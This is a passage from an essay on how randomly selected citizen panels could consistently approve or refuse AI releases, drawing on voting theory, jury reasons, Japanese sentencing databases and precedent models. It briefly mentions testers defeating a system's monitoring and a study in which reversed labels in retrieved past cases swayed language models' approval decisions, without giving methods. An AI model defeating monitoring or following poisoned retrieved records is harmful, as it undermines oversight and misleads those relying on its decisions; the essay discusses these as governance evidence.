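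List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a better voting rule will not remove the problem. They considered procedures that turn members' judgments on connected questions into group judgments, and set three conditions. The procedure must work for any combination of views, provided each member is consistent. It must give every member equal weight. It must also treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and by the same rule throughout. No procedure that meets these conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

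A panel therefore has to give something up. It could let a chair resolve the conflict, but that would be odd in a body whose members have equal standing because a lottery chose them. It could require more than two-thirds support for any answer, yes or no, to each of the three questions. The answers would then never contradict each other, but some questions might go unanswered.

List and Pettit show that majority voting avoids this problem if the number of members is odd and they can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. Members who differ only in how cautious they are can be lined up this way. Members 2 and 3 can't be lined up this way with Member 1, because one fears computer attacks and the other fears biological weapons. Discussion might lead a real panel to vote in a way that fits such an order, but organizers can't count on it.

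The most practical solution is to have the panel vote on the criteria and let those votes determine the outcome, even if most members would have preferred a different one. Under this rule, the release in the table would pass.

### Voting on the criteria or on the outcome

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a group should vote on the outcome or on each reason separately. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) argues that neither method is always better. Three friends choosing a restaurant should count preferences, not vote separately on whether food matters more than distance. Members of an approval panel, however, are applying a public standard on other people's behalf, and they can be wrong about whether a system meets it.

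If there is a right answer, we can compare how often each method misses it. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) assumes that every member has the same chance of judging each criterion correctly, independently of the other members and of the other criterion. If that chance is 70%, a panel of 25 that votes by simple majority would perform as follows.

| | Vote on each criterion | Vote on the outcome |
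|---|---|---|
| Refuses a release whose safeguards are both adequate | 3.5% | 54% |
| Approves a release with only one adequate safeguard | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| Two panels disagree about the adequate release | 7% | 50% |
| Two panels disagree about the flawed release | 3% | 0.1% |

The difference in the first row is large because a member who has a 70% chance of accepting each safeguard has only a 49% chance of accepting both. With three criteria the figure falls to 34%, so adding criteria pushes outcome votes toward refusal even when the system meets every one of them. Adding members does not help. Alabert and Farré note that the paradox becomes almost certain as the panel grows if both criteria are satisfied and individual accuracy is below about 71% (the square root of one-half).

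Outcome voting is much better at stopping flawed releases. If adequate releases and releases with one flaw were equally common, outcome voting would be the better method in this example only if approving a flawed release were more than about 30 times as bad as refusing an adequate one. Someone could reasonably believe it is that bad when the developer intends to publish the system's weights.

Both the result of a decision and the reasons for it matter to later panels. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, show that voting on the criteria is always the better way to reach the right answer for the right reasons. Voting on the outcome can produce the right answer more often when the panel is small, its members are not very accurate and few applicants deserve approval, but the additional right answers are reached for the wrong reasons. For example, a panel might refuse a dangerous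 system because it wrongly faulted a safeguard that worked and missed one that didn't. The refusal would protect the public, but the panel's reasons would mislead the next panel.

Voting yes or no on the criteria doesn't record how sure members are, a weakness the table does not show. Kornhauser and Sager make this point with a vote on climate policy. For release A, suppose all 25 members are 70% sure that each safeguard is adequate, and the two questions are unrelated. They will vote unanimously for both criteria, although each thinks it slightly more likely than not that at least one safeguard is inadequate. The standard should therefore define how sure a member must be before voting "adequate". Requiring 95% confidence on each of two criteria would leave a member about 90% sure of both.

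*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that judges hold a "metavote", in which they discuss which method suits the case and then vote on it. This seems a bad idea for rotating panels. Members would usually be able to tell which method favored their side, and different panels would choose different methods. In the example above, if one panel voted on the criteria and another on the outcome, they would disagree about the adequate release 54% of the time. It would be better for the approval standard to require every panel to decide by voting on the criteria, and to record the members' overall view alongside the result, as in the specimen. If the two differed, later panels would know that the criteria may have left out something the members cared about.

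### Agreeing on the answer but not on the theory

A panel may also agree on a result when no single reason for it has majority support. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a community voting on whether to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of the members oppose the change, a third support it on grounds of equality, and a third support it on grounds of autonomy. The change has majority support even though two-thirds of the members reject each argument for it.

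Cass Sunstein, who worked on the mock-jury experiments described earlier, defended agreements of this sort in his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements". He argued that people with very different moral or political theories can often agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it, and that judges should usually stop there. By doing so, they save time, show respect for colleagues whose deepest commitments they don't share, and avoid announcing a grand principle that turns out badly in the next case.

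Citizens can agree on reasons for a decision without first settling their philosophical differences. One member might want system B to ask for confirmation before every payment because she worries about fraud victims, while another thinks machines should not control money at all. Both can sign a sentence such as "B must ask the user to confirm each payment, because mistaken payments are hard to reverse." The next panel can apply that reason to another system without knowing what either member thinks about machines.

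But Sunstein's argument works only if the members share some reason at that modest level. If they agree only that B should have a condition, the next panel has little to apply. In that case the members should record their separate reasons and how many of them held each one, and let later panels treat the decision as weaker guidance.

### Getting reasons from people who are not judges

Traditional juries usually give no reasons, so European courts have had to work out what a group of lay people can reasonably provide. The leading case is *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010, reproduced on the legal site lagen.nu). A Belgian jury convicted Taxquet of murdering a former government minister after a trial of more than two months. The judge put 32 questions to the jurors. Only four concerned Taxquet, worded the same as those for his seven co-defendants, and the jury answered yes to all four.

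The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the trial was unfair, because Taxquet could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jury or how it saw his role. But the court did not require juries to give reasons. It accepted that precise questions put to the jury can make up for the lack of reasons, as in the French trial of Maurice Papon, where the jury answered 768 of them.

When every panel answers the same list of questions, an approval body can easily see where two panels differed, but the answers are less useful for explaining why. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), a jury had convicted a defendant of murder without explaining why it disagreed with the psychiatric experts, who had all concluded that she could not control her actions. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of her right to a fair trial, by ten votes to seven, because the trial as a whole had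 made the verdict understandable. That standard may be fair to defendants, but it would be too lenient to keep panels' decisions consistent. If a panel approved a system that every evaluator thought unsafe, the next panel would need to know whether the first panel had doubted the tests or accepted the risk.

After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's case, Belgium changed its law in 2009 so that jurors reached a verdict alone and judges then joined them to write down the main reasons. Judge Jebens, in a separate opinion in *Taxquet*, doubted that reasons written with judges who had missed the deliberations could truly reflect the jurors' views. In Ireland, a Dublin judge planned to ask a jury for its reasons in light of the European rulings, but dropped the plan after both the prosecution and the defense objected, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury*.

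During Taxquet's case, the French government told the European Court that citizen participation had always weighed against giving reasons. Parliament nevertheless introduced them the following year. Since 2012, the presiding judge or another professional judge has written a short statement of the main points that persuaded the court to convict. French judges deliberate and vote with the jurors, so the judge who writes the statement took part in the deliberations. The statement is likely to be clearer than one written by jurors, but the judge can choose which of the jurors' reasons to record. Citizen panels would face the same risk if staff drafted their reasons.

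Spanish jurors write the reasons for their own verdicts. They list the facts they consider proved and not proved, declare the defendant guilty or not guilty, explain briefly which evidence persuaded them, and record any incidents during their discussions. The presiding judge can send a poorly reasoned verdict back to the same jurors, as happened in a case in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025). If the judge accepts it, an appeal court may annul it. Toledo Diario's *un juez ordena repetir el juicio a un hombre acusado de asesinar* describes a man who won a new trial for the murder of his wife partly because the jury had not explained which evidence supported its conclusion. Courts can also revoke acquittals for lack of reasons. In *Sentencia 169/2004, de 6 de octubre de 2004* (2004), Spain's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional, let stand one such decision in a murder case,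 with one dissent.

How well Spanish jurors must explain their verdicts is still in dispute. In *La motivación del veredicto tergiversada en la jurisprudencia del Tribunal Supremo*, Igartua Salaverría argues that the Supreme Court distorts the law by holding that lay people need not reason like professional judges, that a brief explanation is enough, and that the presiding judge may fill in what is missing. For citizen panels, the most useful part of the Spanish system is the power to return weak reasons to the jurors while they are still together. Annulment is a poor remedy for inconsistency, because a new jury may reach a different verdict for reasons unrelated to the flaw in the first one.

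In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which officially began in 2010, about two dozen randomly selected voters studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet, with key findings and arguments for and against. That year, 21 panelists opposed a measure to lengthen some prison sentences and 3 supported it, and both groups explained their position. The statements are good evidence that ordinary people, with help from facilitators, can write short, readable reasons about a technical subject. However, these panels advised voters rather than applying a standard, and nobody could appeal on the grounds that a key finding was vague.

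It would be sensible for approval panel members to vote on a fixed list of questions about the criteria and then write a page of reasons themselves. Geneva's former jury system is a possible model for keeping an accurate record. A registrar sat in on the deliberations and noted the jury's decisions and reasons, while the presiding judge could assist but could not give an opinion on guilt.

### Whether giving reasons improves judgment

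Written reasons are useful to later readers, but they might also make the panel itself think better. The large body of research on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to somebody, has produced mixed findings. Hall (2015) notes that accountability has both reduced and amplified cognitive biases, and the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls it "no panacea".

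The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock explained much of this variation in a 1999 review. People tend to think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to go along with it. If they learn that they must justify themselves only after committing to a decision, they tend to defend what they have done. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock contrasts "preemptive self-criticism", in which people try to anticipate reasonable objections, with "post-decisional bolstering", in which they hold more firmly to what they decided.

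Experienced professionals can also respond badly to accountability. The study *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that the people they answered to would accept over more accurate information.

Future panels come close to Lerner and Tetlock's ideal audience, which is well informed and has unknown views. They will have studied the same subject, and nobody can know their views because the lottery has not yet chosen them. The press and the developer are worse audiences, since everyone knows what the developer wants. Organizers should therefore tell panel members on the first day that they will be explaining their decision to the next panel.

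There is less evidence on whether giving reasons makes judgments more consistent. In a 1983 experiment, Hagafors and Brehmer found that having to justify a series of judgments could make people apply their own rules more consistently. But two people might each become more consistent and still disagree because their rules differ. Giving reasons can also make judgments worse. In a 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analyzed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams before rating them agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply rated them. The students may have focused on whatever was easiest to put into words. A panel could do the same with a release file, dwelling on a clear test score and ignoring a vague but justified worry about the developer's record. Nobody appears to have tested whether written reasons reduce disagreement between panels, so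 it would be worth running a noise audit that asks only half of the panels for reasons.

### Boilerplate, invented reasons and secret evidence

A panel that must give reasons may still give useless ones, such as "the safeguards are proportionate to the risks", which would fit A, B and almost any other approved system. An approval body could test for this kind of boilerplate by showing the file for B to two groups of readers. One group would also see the March panel's full decision on A, and the other only the result. Both groups would then say how they think that panel would have decided on B. If readers of the full decision agree with each other no more than the other readers do, the reasons did not help them apply the decision to B.

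Reasons invented after a decision are hard to catch because the people who give them may be sincere. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped the photographs so that people saw the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained choices they had not made. A panel that writes its reasons after voting could easily do something similar. To guard against this, members can privately note their main consideration on each criterion before the discussion, and the panel can draft its findings before the final vote. If the draft doesn't support the decision they expect to make, members can still change either. Auditors could also compare the private notes with the published reasons.

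Some of the evidence will have to stay secret. A panel that explains exactly how testers got dangerous biological information out of a system tells everyone else how to do it, and developers will want to protect commercial details. But *Taxquet* also shows the danger of giving no reasons. An anonymous informant had incriminated the defendant, and because the jury did not explain its verdict, the European Court could not determine whether the conviction rested on the informant's evidence.

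Panels could publish one version of the decision and keep a confidential annex. The public version would state which criterion the secret evidence concerned, who verified it, whether it was decisive, and roughly how far the system was above or below the required level, without describing the method. Later panels would read the annex under the same confidentiality rules as the original panel. Otherwise they would be comparing a system they had studied in full with an incomplete account of the earlier one, and could not reliably tell whether the two releases were alike.

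## Building a register of past decisions

Written reasons help a later panel only if it can find them. After a few years there will be more decisions than a new member can read, so a panel will need to find the few past releases that resemble the one it is reviewing. A *register* is a searchable record of past cases, decisions, votes, conditions and reasons. Its designers have to choose the fields carefully, because later panels can search only for what earlier ones recorded.

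### What each entry should contain

The table shows a possible entry for release A, based on the specimen decision, with some invented details and later events.

| Field | Entry for release A | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | With safeguards off, completed 22 of 30 simulated network break-ins | Scores public, test tasks for panels only |
| Form of access | Version 1, run on the developer's servers, with web search and code only | Public |
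| Safeguards | No useful biological help in 596 of 600 attempts; monitoring cut off 38 of 40 testers | Results public, methods of attack for panels only |
| Conditions | No new tools without a new application; defeats of safeguards reported within 72 hours | Public |
| Votes | Biological 19 to 6, cyber 16 to 9, overall view 14 to 11 | Totals public, names withheld |
| Decisive reason | A cannot send messages, spend money or operate other companies' software | Public |
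| Later incidents | August: a new technique got past the monitoring in 9 of 40 attempts | Public, without the technique |
| Obsolete tests | September: evaluators retired the break-in test after its tasks leaked | Public |

The last two fields need updating long after the panel has finished its work. The March panel wrote that it would change its answer if a method defeated the monitoring in more than one attempt in ten. The August technique did so in more than two in ten. Without the update, a panel that found A's approval in October would be relying on a decision that the March panel would probably have reversed.

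Old test results are hard to compare with results from newer tests. If A completed 22 of 30 tasks on one test and a new system completes 14 of 30 on a harder one, nobody can tell from the scores which system is more dangerous. The register should keep the old score, mark the test as obsolete and include the reason. Evaluators could also run each new test on a few systems that earlier panels judged, provided developers keep those versions available. Without some such link between old and new tests, precedents about capability may become useless within a year or two.

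Incident records also tell later panels about mistaken approvals but almost never about mistaken refusals. A wrongly approved system may cause visible harm, whereas a wrongly refused one is not released, so there is no record of it being used safely. Later panels may therefore grow stricter than the evidence warrants. Recording how approved systems performed when nothing went wrong, including how many people used them and for how long, would partly correct this bias. If a refused system later goes on sale in another country, the register should also include its record there.

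Withdrawn applications also need entries. A developer that expects a refusal may pull out before the vote, and leaving that case out of the register would make approval look easier than it was.

Each entry would link to the public decision and its confidential annex. Even panels would not need to know how each member voted, and publishing names would expose members to pressure. Inaccurate public entries would do more harm than missing ones, so the developer and the evaluators should be able to ask for a correction, and the original wording should stay visible.

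### When a past case applies to a new one

A search may show that a new release is similar to one approved earlier, but not whether refusing the new one would contradict that approval. The philosopher John Horty developed two models of precedent that give an exact answer, at least once people agree on what counts for and against a release.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out both models. A case is a set of *factors*, each of which favors one side or the other. In the *reason model*, a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which is a set of factors on the winning side that the decider considered sufficient for that outcome. The decision establishes that this reason outweighs all the opposing factors in that case combined, so the same reason, alone or with more factors supporting it, also outweighs any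 smaller set of those opposing factors. A later decision is consistent with the record unless it requires one set of factors both to outweigh another and to be outweighed by it.

Suppose A had two factors in its favor, effective monitoring (M) and a staged release (S), and one against it, strong cyber capability (K). If the panel approved A because the monitoring outweighed the capability, the register contains the priority {M} > {K}.

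Release C has the same monitoring and capability as A but no staged release. The reason for approving A is present in C, and C has no new factor against it, so a later panel must approve C to remain consistent. In Horty's other model, the *result model*, the reason always includes every factor on the winning side. The priority from A would then be {M, S} > {K}, and since C lacks S, the panel could decide either way. Including fewer factors in the reason therefore makes a precedent apply to more cases.

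Release B has M, S and K, and it can also act through outside tools (T). The approval of A says nothing about whether M outweighs K and T together. If T counts as a factor against release, the June panel may approve or refuse B, but the reason it gives matters:

- If it refuses B because of K and T together, the record stays consistent.
- If it refuses B because of T alone, the record also stays consistent, but later panels must then refuse any system with such tools and no safeguards beyond M and S, even if it is poor at hacking.
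- If it refuses B because of K alone, it contradicts the decision on A, where M was enough to outweigh K.
- If it approves B because of M, then M now outweighs K and T together, and the next system with similar tools and monitoring must pass.

In the specimen decision, the March panel instead reasoned that A could not act through outside tools. That factor favors release, and B lacks it. The precedent therefore doesn't apply to B, so the June panel is free to decide either way under this version too.

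Software could compare a draft decision with the register and warn the panel of any contradiction before it votes. It would need to catch contradictions early, because they spread to later cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one court decides for the plaintiff, and a later court decides for the defendant in a case where the defendant's position is weaker. A third case can then be bound by both precedents, in opposite directions. With AI releases, this would happen if one panel approved a system because of M despite K, and another refused a system with M, S and K. The first precedent would require approval of release C and the second would require refusal, so the panel would need another rule to decide which to follow.

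People still have to make the hardest judgments when using these models. Whether tools count against a release depends on the approval standard. If the standard ignores tools, T is not a factor and the panel must approve B. If they count both ways, the register would have to split T into two factors, greater usefulness and greater power to do harm. Factors in the basic models are also either present or absent, which hides the difference between monitoring that stops 38 out of 40 testers and monitoring that stops 30. Horty later extended his approach to factors that come in degrees.

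A panel could also avoid following a precedent it dislikes by inventing a factor, since every release has something new about it. The approval standard should therefore list the recognized factors. A panel could add to the list, but it would have to explain why the new factor is relevant, and later panels would see the addition.

A register that stores outcomes without reasons can't support this kind of checking. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, observes that a precedent gives later judges an example, in its facts, and a rule, in its holding, and that several rules may fit the same past cases equally well. Japanese courts had a similar problem for decades. According to Okaue (2012), in *Some Theoretical Problems Concerning the Sentencing under the Lay-Judge System in Japan*, professional judges often listed the aggravating and mitigating factors in a case without saying how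 much weight each one had, so researchers could hardly tell what had produced the sentence.

### Japan's lay judges and their sentencing database

Japan has the closest existing counterpart to a register for randomly chosen citizens. Since May 2009, its courts have tried the most serious crimes before panels that normally have three professional judges and six lay judges, drawn at random from the electoral rolls for a single case. Together they decide guilt and the sentence. *Japan's Lay Judge System Marks 15 Years* (2024) reports that 124,017 people had served as lay judges or alternates by the system's fifteenth anniversary. Yanase, in *The Saiban-in (Lay Judge) Trial System and Its Democratic Impact*, counts 839 lay judge trials in 2022, only 1.4% of criminal trials in the district courts.

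The consistency problem arises in sentencing. Japanese law allows anything from five years in prison to death for homicide, and before 2009 judges kept sentences consistent by following an unwritten going rate that they learned on the job. Okaue explains that lay judges don't know this rate. Yet Weber, in *The New Japanese Jury System*, argues that the reformers wanted consistent and predictable decisions as well as a more democratic process.

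The Supreme Court responded by building a database of past sentences. *Fuzzy sentencing*, a post on the blog Mutantfrog, quotes a 2009 report about it from the *Yomiuri* newspaper. Terminals in district courts gave access to about 2,300 sentences imposed since April 2008. The system organized them into ten categories, including whether the offender had planned the crime and what kind of weapon was involved. Users entered the features of a case and saw a bar chart of the range of sentences in similar cases. Prosecutors and defense lawyers could also search the database, but Okaue notes that the public could not. The Supreme Court said the results were material for discussion and did not restrain the panel.

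In the first lay-judge trial, the defense lawyer found past sentences of 3 to 10 years, the prosecutors asked for 16, and the panel imposed 15. Mutantfrog took this as some evidence that lay judges would think for themselves. The panel may instead have thought the lawyer's cases weren't comparable.

Sentencing statistics allow a rough check on whether sentences became more scattered. The Courts of Japan published the number of defendants whose sentences fell in each two-year band, for judges sitting alone and for lay-judge panels. The table shows the range containing the middle half of sentences for three offenses, estimated from those counts, with suspended sentences treated as the lightest.

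| Offense | Judges alone, April 2008 to March 2012 | Lay-judge panels, to May 2012 | Lay-judge panels, June 2012 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 7.4 to 16.6 years | 5.9 to 16.6 years | 6.3 to 16.1 years |
| Injury causing death | 3.3 to 6.5 years | 3.7 to 8.0 years | 3.4 to 7.9 years |
| Rape causing death or injury | 3.8 to 8.8 years | 5.0 to 9.8 years | 5.3 to 10.6 years |

For murder, the range of sentences widened from about 9 years to 11 and then narrowed to 10. For injury causing death, it widened from about 3 years to more than 4 and stayed there. For rape causing death or injury, sentences became heavier but hardly more spread out.

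The Supreme Court of Japan's *裁判員裁判実施状況の検証報告書* (2012) reviewed the system's first three years. The most common prison terms became longer for five of the eight offenses it examined, but the share of convicted defendants who received suspended sentences rose from 13.0% to 15.6%. This fits Okaue's impression that lay judges were severe toward sexual offenders but sympathetic toward others, such as people who had killed a sick parent after years of exhausting care. Okaue also called early lay-judge sentencing "very chaotic", but that seems too strong because the ranges changed only modestly.

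The spread of sentences reflects both noise and real differences between crimes, and some of the change may have come from other reforms, such as letting victims give their opinions in court. Appeal courts overturned 5.3% of judge-only decisions for improper sentences, but only 0.6% of lay-judge decisions. However, appeal judges had broadly agreed to defer to lay-judge panels unless a sentence was clearly unreasonable, so the drop is weak evidence that the sentences were consistent.

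The figures also can't isolate the effect of the database. Lay-judge panels had it from the beginning, three people on every panel already knew the usual sentences, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled on how far a panel may depart from past sentences. Japan's experience does show that panels with members randomly selected for a single case can reach fairly stable outcomes when the newcomers have both records and experienced colleagues.

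A bar chart can show a meaningful range across 2,300 sentences, but it would be less useful for AI releases because a register may hold only a few dozen decisions for years, most of them yes or no. A chart might still help with conditions that involve a number, such as the length of a waiting period. For the approval decision itself, panels will get more from reading a few similar cases closely.

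### Before or after forming an opinion

Lay judges who see a chart of past sentences before thinking about the case may simply choose something near the middle, while those who see it afterward may defend the figure they first had in mind. Saeki and Watamura (2018), in *The Impact of Previous Sentencing Trends on Lay Judges’ Sentencing Decisions*, tested the order with a video of a fictional trial and an invented chart. About half of the participants proposed a sentence before seeing the chart, and the rest only afterward.

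The main analysis used up to 94 participants, after the researchers excluded people who admitted to not concentrating or left more than one page of a questionnaire blank. The two groups' answers about the sentence differed by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers included the excluded people, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.10), and they describe the result as "not stable". Including them also made another result statistically significant (p = 0.012), which was that people who had first proposed a sentence changed it after seeing the chart.

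Saeki and Watamura said in an earlier conference abstract, *The Impact of Sentencing Decisions about Similar Cases and Others' Opinion* (2014), that such charts powerfully affect lay judges. The later results are too fragile to show how much the order matters. The participants also never deliberated, whereas real lay judges discuss the chart with three professional judges.

Japanese practice suggests another way to reduce the pressure to follow the chart. A 2012 study by the Supreme Court's training institute says professional and lay judges should set up the search together, so that lay judges understand where the chart comes from. It also says lay judges should see past sentences even if they would rather not. Some former lay judges have objected that there is little point in citizens taking part if past sentences decide the punishment. An approval body will face the same complaint, and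 can answer it better if its members can explain why they followed or rejected a past case.

### Experiments with precedents

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past cases make decisions more consistent. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether comments should stay up, and 60 people from a survey platform to rate how toxic social media posts were. Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw 15 similar past cases for each new one and marked which applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision.

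Chen and Zhang measured accuracy by whether a decision matched what the community or demographic group had decided. In four of the five groups, working from cases was 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than working from rules. When language models did the same tasks, the gains in those four groups were 21 to 33 points. The exception was a Reddit community where people ask strangers to judge their behavior. Its moderators were lenient in unclear cases, which may have left less for precedents to clarify.

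Participants in the case condition also gave their own final decision, which the precedents did not constrain. In the four groups that had benefited, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. People may have read the relevant cases, said that they applied, and then followed their own judgment. But the samples were small, so the precedents could still have had some effect, and in the lenient Reddit community the free decisions were 20 points better than those based on rules.

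This is the best evidence here that a register could make panels more consistent, but it comes from quick decisions by individuals who did not deliberate. The correct answers also came from the same source as the precedents, so the experiment rewarded agreement with past decisions whether or not they were right. For an approval body, the lesson is to ask members which cases apply and why, since showing them the cases alone may achieve little.

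Staff will probably use language models to search a large register or summarize similar cases. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* that models can react to past cases in unexpected ways. They gave seven models 65 borderline requests, mostly for refunds, repairs or insurance payments, each with a written policy and three very similar past cases. They then changed the recorded outcomes and the facts of the past cases separately.

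In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. It refused every time when the three past cases were labeled "deny" and approved every time when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across all the requests, changing the labels raised its approval rate by 39 points. An instruction to ignore recorded decisions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Yao and colleagues also reversed every outcome in a store of past cases and used a keyword search to choose which ones DeepSeek saw. Its decisions moved 25 points toward the wrong labels. The largest Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no tendency to follow the labels.

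But the facts of the past cases affected every Claude and GPT model. When Yao and colleagues removed the labels, the models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a new request after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. For example, ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to a past case in which a guest had no running water at all. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human consensus in 95% of its decisions without past cases, but did so less often when it saw unlabeled ones.

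*Judge AI* (2026) points to a different risk. It gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and the model, like a group of students before it, applied precedent more strictly than the judges did. A panel relying on such a model's summary might think a past decision left it less choice than it did. Models may help find relevant cases, but members should read the original entries, and staff should repeat tests like those of Yao and colleagues whenever they change the model.

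### Choosing the comparison cases

The choice of which entries to compare can decide the result, even if every entry is accurate. New Jersey's courts faced this problem when reviewing death sentences, before the state abolished the death penalty in 2007. The state's Supreme Court compared each sentence with others to see whether it was disproportionate, and a consultant built a database for these comparisons.

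In *State v. Marshall* (1992), the court included in the comparison all homicides that were eligible for the death penalty, even if the prosecutor had never sought it. The legislature amended the law that year to limit the comparison to similar cases that had ended in a death sentence.

Whether a death sentence looks unusual depends on which cases it is compared with. Suppose that 100 similar killings were eligible for the death penalty, that prosecutors sought it in 25 of them, and that juries imposed it in 10. The death-sentence rate is 10% among all eligible cases, but 40% among those in which prosecutors sought it. If the comparison pool contains only death sentences, the rate is always 100%, and comparing rates could never show that a sentence was out of line.

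The same thing could happen to system B. Suppose the register holds twelve past releases with monitoring as good as B's, and panels approved nine of them. It also holds five releases that could act through outside tools, and panels approved one. Refusing B would look like a departure from past practice to a panel that searched for similar safeguards, but so would approving it to a panel that searched for similar tools, even though both searches are accurate. Searching for both features might return only two cases, too few for a meaningful percentage.

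Choosing a pool, like choosing factors, therefore requires judging which features of a release matter most. Panel members should make that judgment openly. If staff alone choose the search terms, they may settle much of the case before the panel discusses it.

### Using the register during a case

There is little evidence on when to show members past outcomes, but it makes sense for them to form a first view beforehand. The private notes they make before the discussion can record this view if they include which way each member leans on each criterion. Auditors can later compare the notes with the votes to see how far past decisions moved the panel.

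Before searching the register, members would agree on the search terms, starting with the factors that appeared most often in their notes, which staff could count without seeing members' names. They would run at least two searches, one based on the strongest considerations for approval and one on the strongest against. For each search, they would see the total number of approvals, refusals and withdrawals, then read the closest approvals and the closest refusals in full. The register would include a log of the searches, so that a later panel could see which cases an earlier panel had compared and which it had missed.

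Members should spend most of the discussion on differences between cases. For each past case, they would mark whether it applies and, if not, name the difference that matters. With A and B, somebody would point to the tools, and if the standard makes tools relevant, the panel would have to decide whether B's safeguards make up for them. If members can't name a relevant difference but still want to refuse B, they either disagree with the decision on A or have not yet found the real reason for their unease. They should work out which before they write anything.

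Finally, the panel would compare its draft reasons with the priorities in the register. It could still contradict an earlier priority, but members would know about the contradiction when they voted and would have to explain it in the decision. An approval body could test this procedure in its noise audits. Half of the duplicate panels would search the register before forming a first view and half afterward, and the body would compare how often the panels in each group disagree.

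## Deciding how far past decisions bind later panels

A panel may find a similar release in the register and conclude that the earlier panel got it wrong. Its options then depend on how binding past decisions are. Panels could be free to ignore them, free to depart from them if they explain why, or required to follow them until a larger body changes them. Courts and regulators have used all three rules, though never for citizen panels approving AI.

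### Ignoring past decisions

The courts of classical Athens had the loosest rule on following past decisions. Each year the city selected 6,000 citizens to judge cases, often 500 at a time. They listened to both sides and voted without deliberating. Nobody instructed them on the law or recorded their reasons, and the loser could not appeal.

The legal historian Adriaan Lanni thinks this made verdicts very hard to predict. *The Law and the Courts in Ancient Greece* (2005), a review of a book of essays, reports Lanni's finding that about a fifth of the surviving court speeches mention earlier verdicts, but only about eight try to identify the reason for a verdict and apply it to the new case. The others mostly urge jurors to be tough on crime, or argue that a city that punished a nobleman harshly should not spare someone of lower status. According to Harvard Law School's *Tracing the rule of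 law to classical Athens*, Lanni believes the unpredictability weakened the courts' authority and encouraged people to sue. Unpredictable panels would likewise give developers a reason to keep applying for approval.

*The Rule of Law in Athenian Democracy* (Harris, 2006) describes the Athenian courts as more orderly. Jurors swore to vote according to the laws, and to rely on their own sense of justice only where no law applied. In roughly 100 surviving speeches, litigants mentioned the duty to follow the law dozens of times but appealed to the promise about justice only twice. They also cited precedents when a law was open to more than one reading. In one famous trial, the law banned awarding crowns to officials who had not yet passed an audit, but it was unclear whether the ban covered all crowns or only those given for the official's work in office. Demosthenes defended the narrower reading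 with numerous precedents, and his side won.

Both scholars depend on speeches by litigants trying to win, and we rarely know the verdict. Harris shows that Athenians valued consistency and expected jurors to care about it, but two juries that sincerely followed the same law could still have disagreed. The review accepts Lanni's argument that binding precedent was impossible without recorded reasons, and leaves open how predictable the verdicts were. In disputes over sea trade, where merchants needed predictable verdicts, the Athenians required a written contract and speakers kept more closely to its terms. So even a city devoted to popular judgment seems to have limited it in commercial cases. An approval body could do the same with a precise standard, but each new panel would have to decide any question the standard left open as if nobody had considered it before.

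### Departing from a precedent with reasons

The Supreme Court of Japan adopted the middle rule in July 2014. A couple in Osaka Prefecture had repeatedly abused their daughter, who died at age one after her father struck her on the head. Prosecutors asked for 10 years in prison for each parent, but the panel of professional and lay judges imposed 15. The Supreme Court reduced the sentences to 10 years for the father and 8 for the mother, who had not struck the blow.

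The panel considered past sentences but objected that the court database held too few cases, and too little detail about each, for an accurate comparison. It also cited recent laws against child abuse as a sign that society wanted heavier punishment. An appeal court upheld the panel's sentences because the law allowed anything from 3 to 20 years and the database results were only for reference.

The Supreme Court agreed that past sentences did not bind the panel. It also accepted that lay judges might deliberately change the pattern, since the legislature had introduced them to bring citizens' views into trials. But it held that a panel must start from a shared, rough understanding of past sentences and give specific, convincing reasons for going beyond them. Umeda's *Sentencing of Parents who Kill Children in Japan* translates what the panel's decision lacked as a "concrete and persuasive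 basis".

Umeda also lists 14 trials over the deaths of abused children between 2002 and 2014. The 15-year sentences in this case were clearly unusual. They were the only ones that exceeded the prosecutors' request, and the only longer sentence was 17 years for a murder. The panel had given reasons, but the Supreme Court found them too weak. When panels must explain departures from precedent, their freedom therefore depends on who judges the explanation. If reviewers never accept one, precedent is in effect binding.

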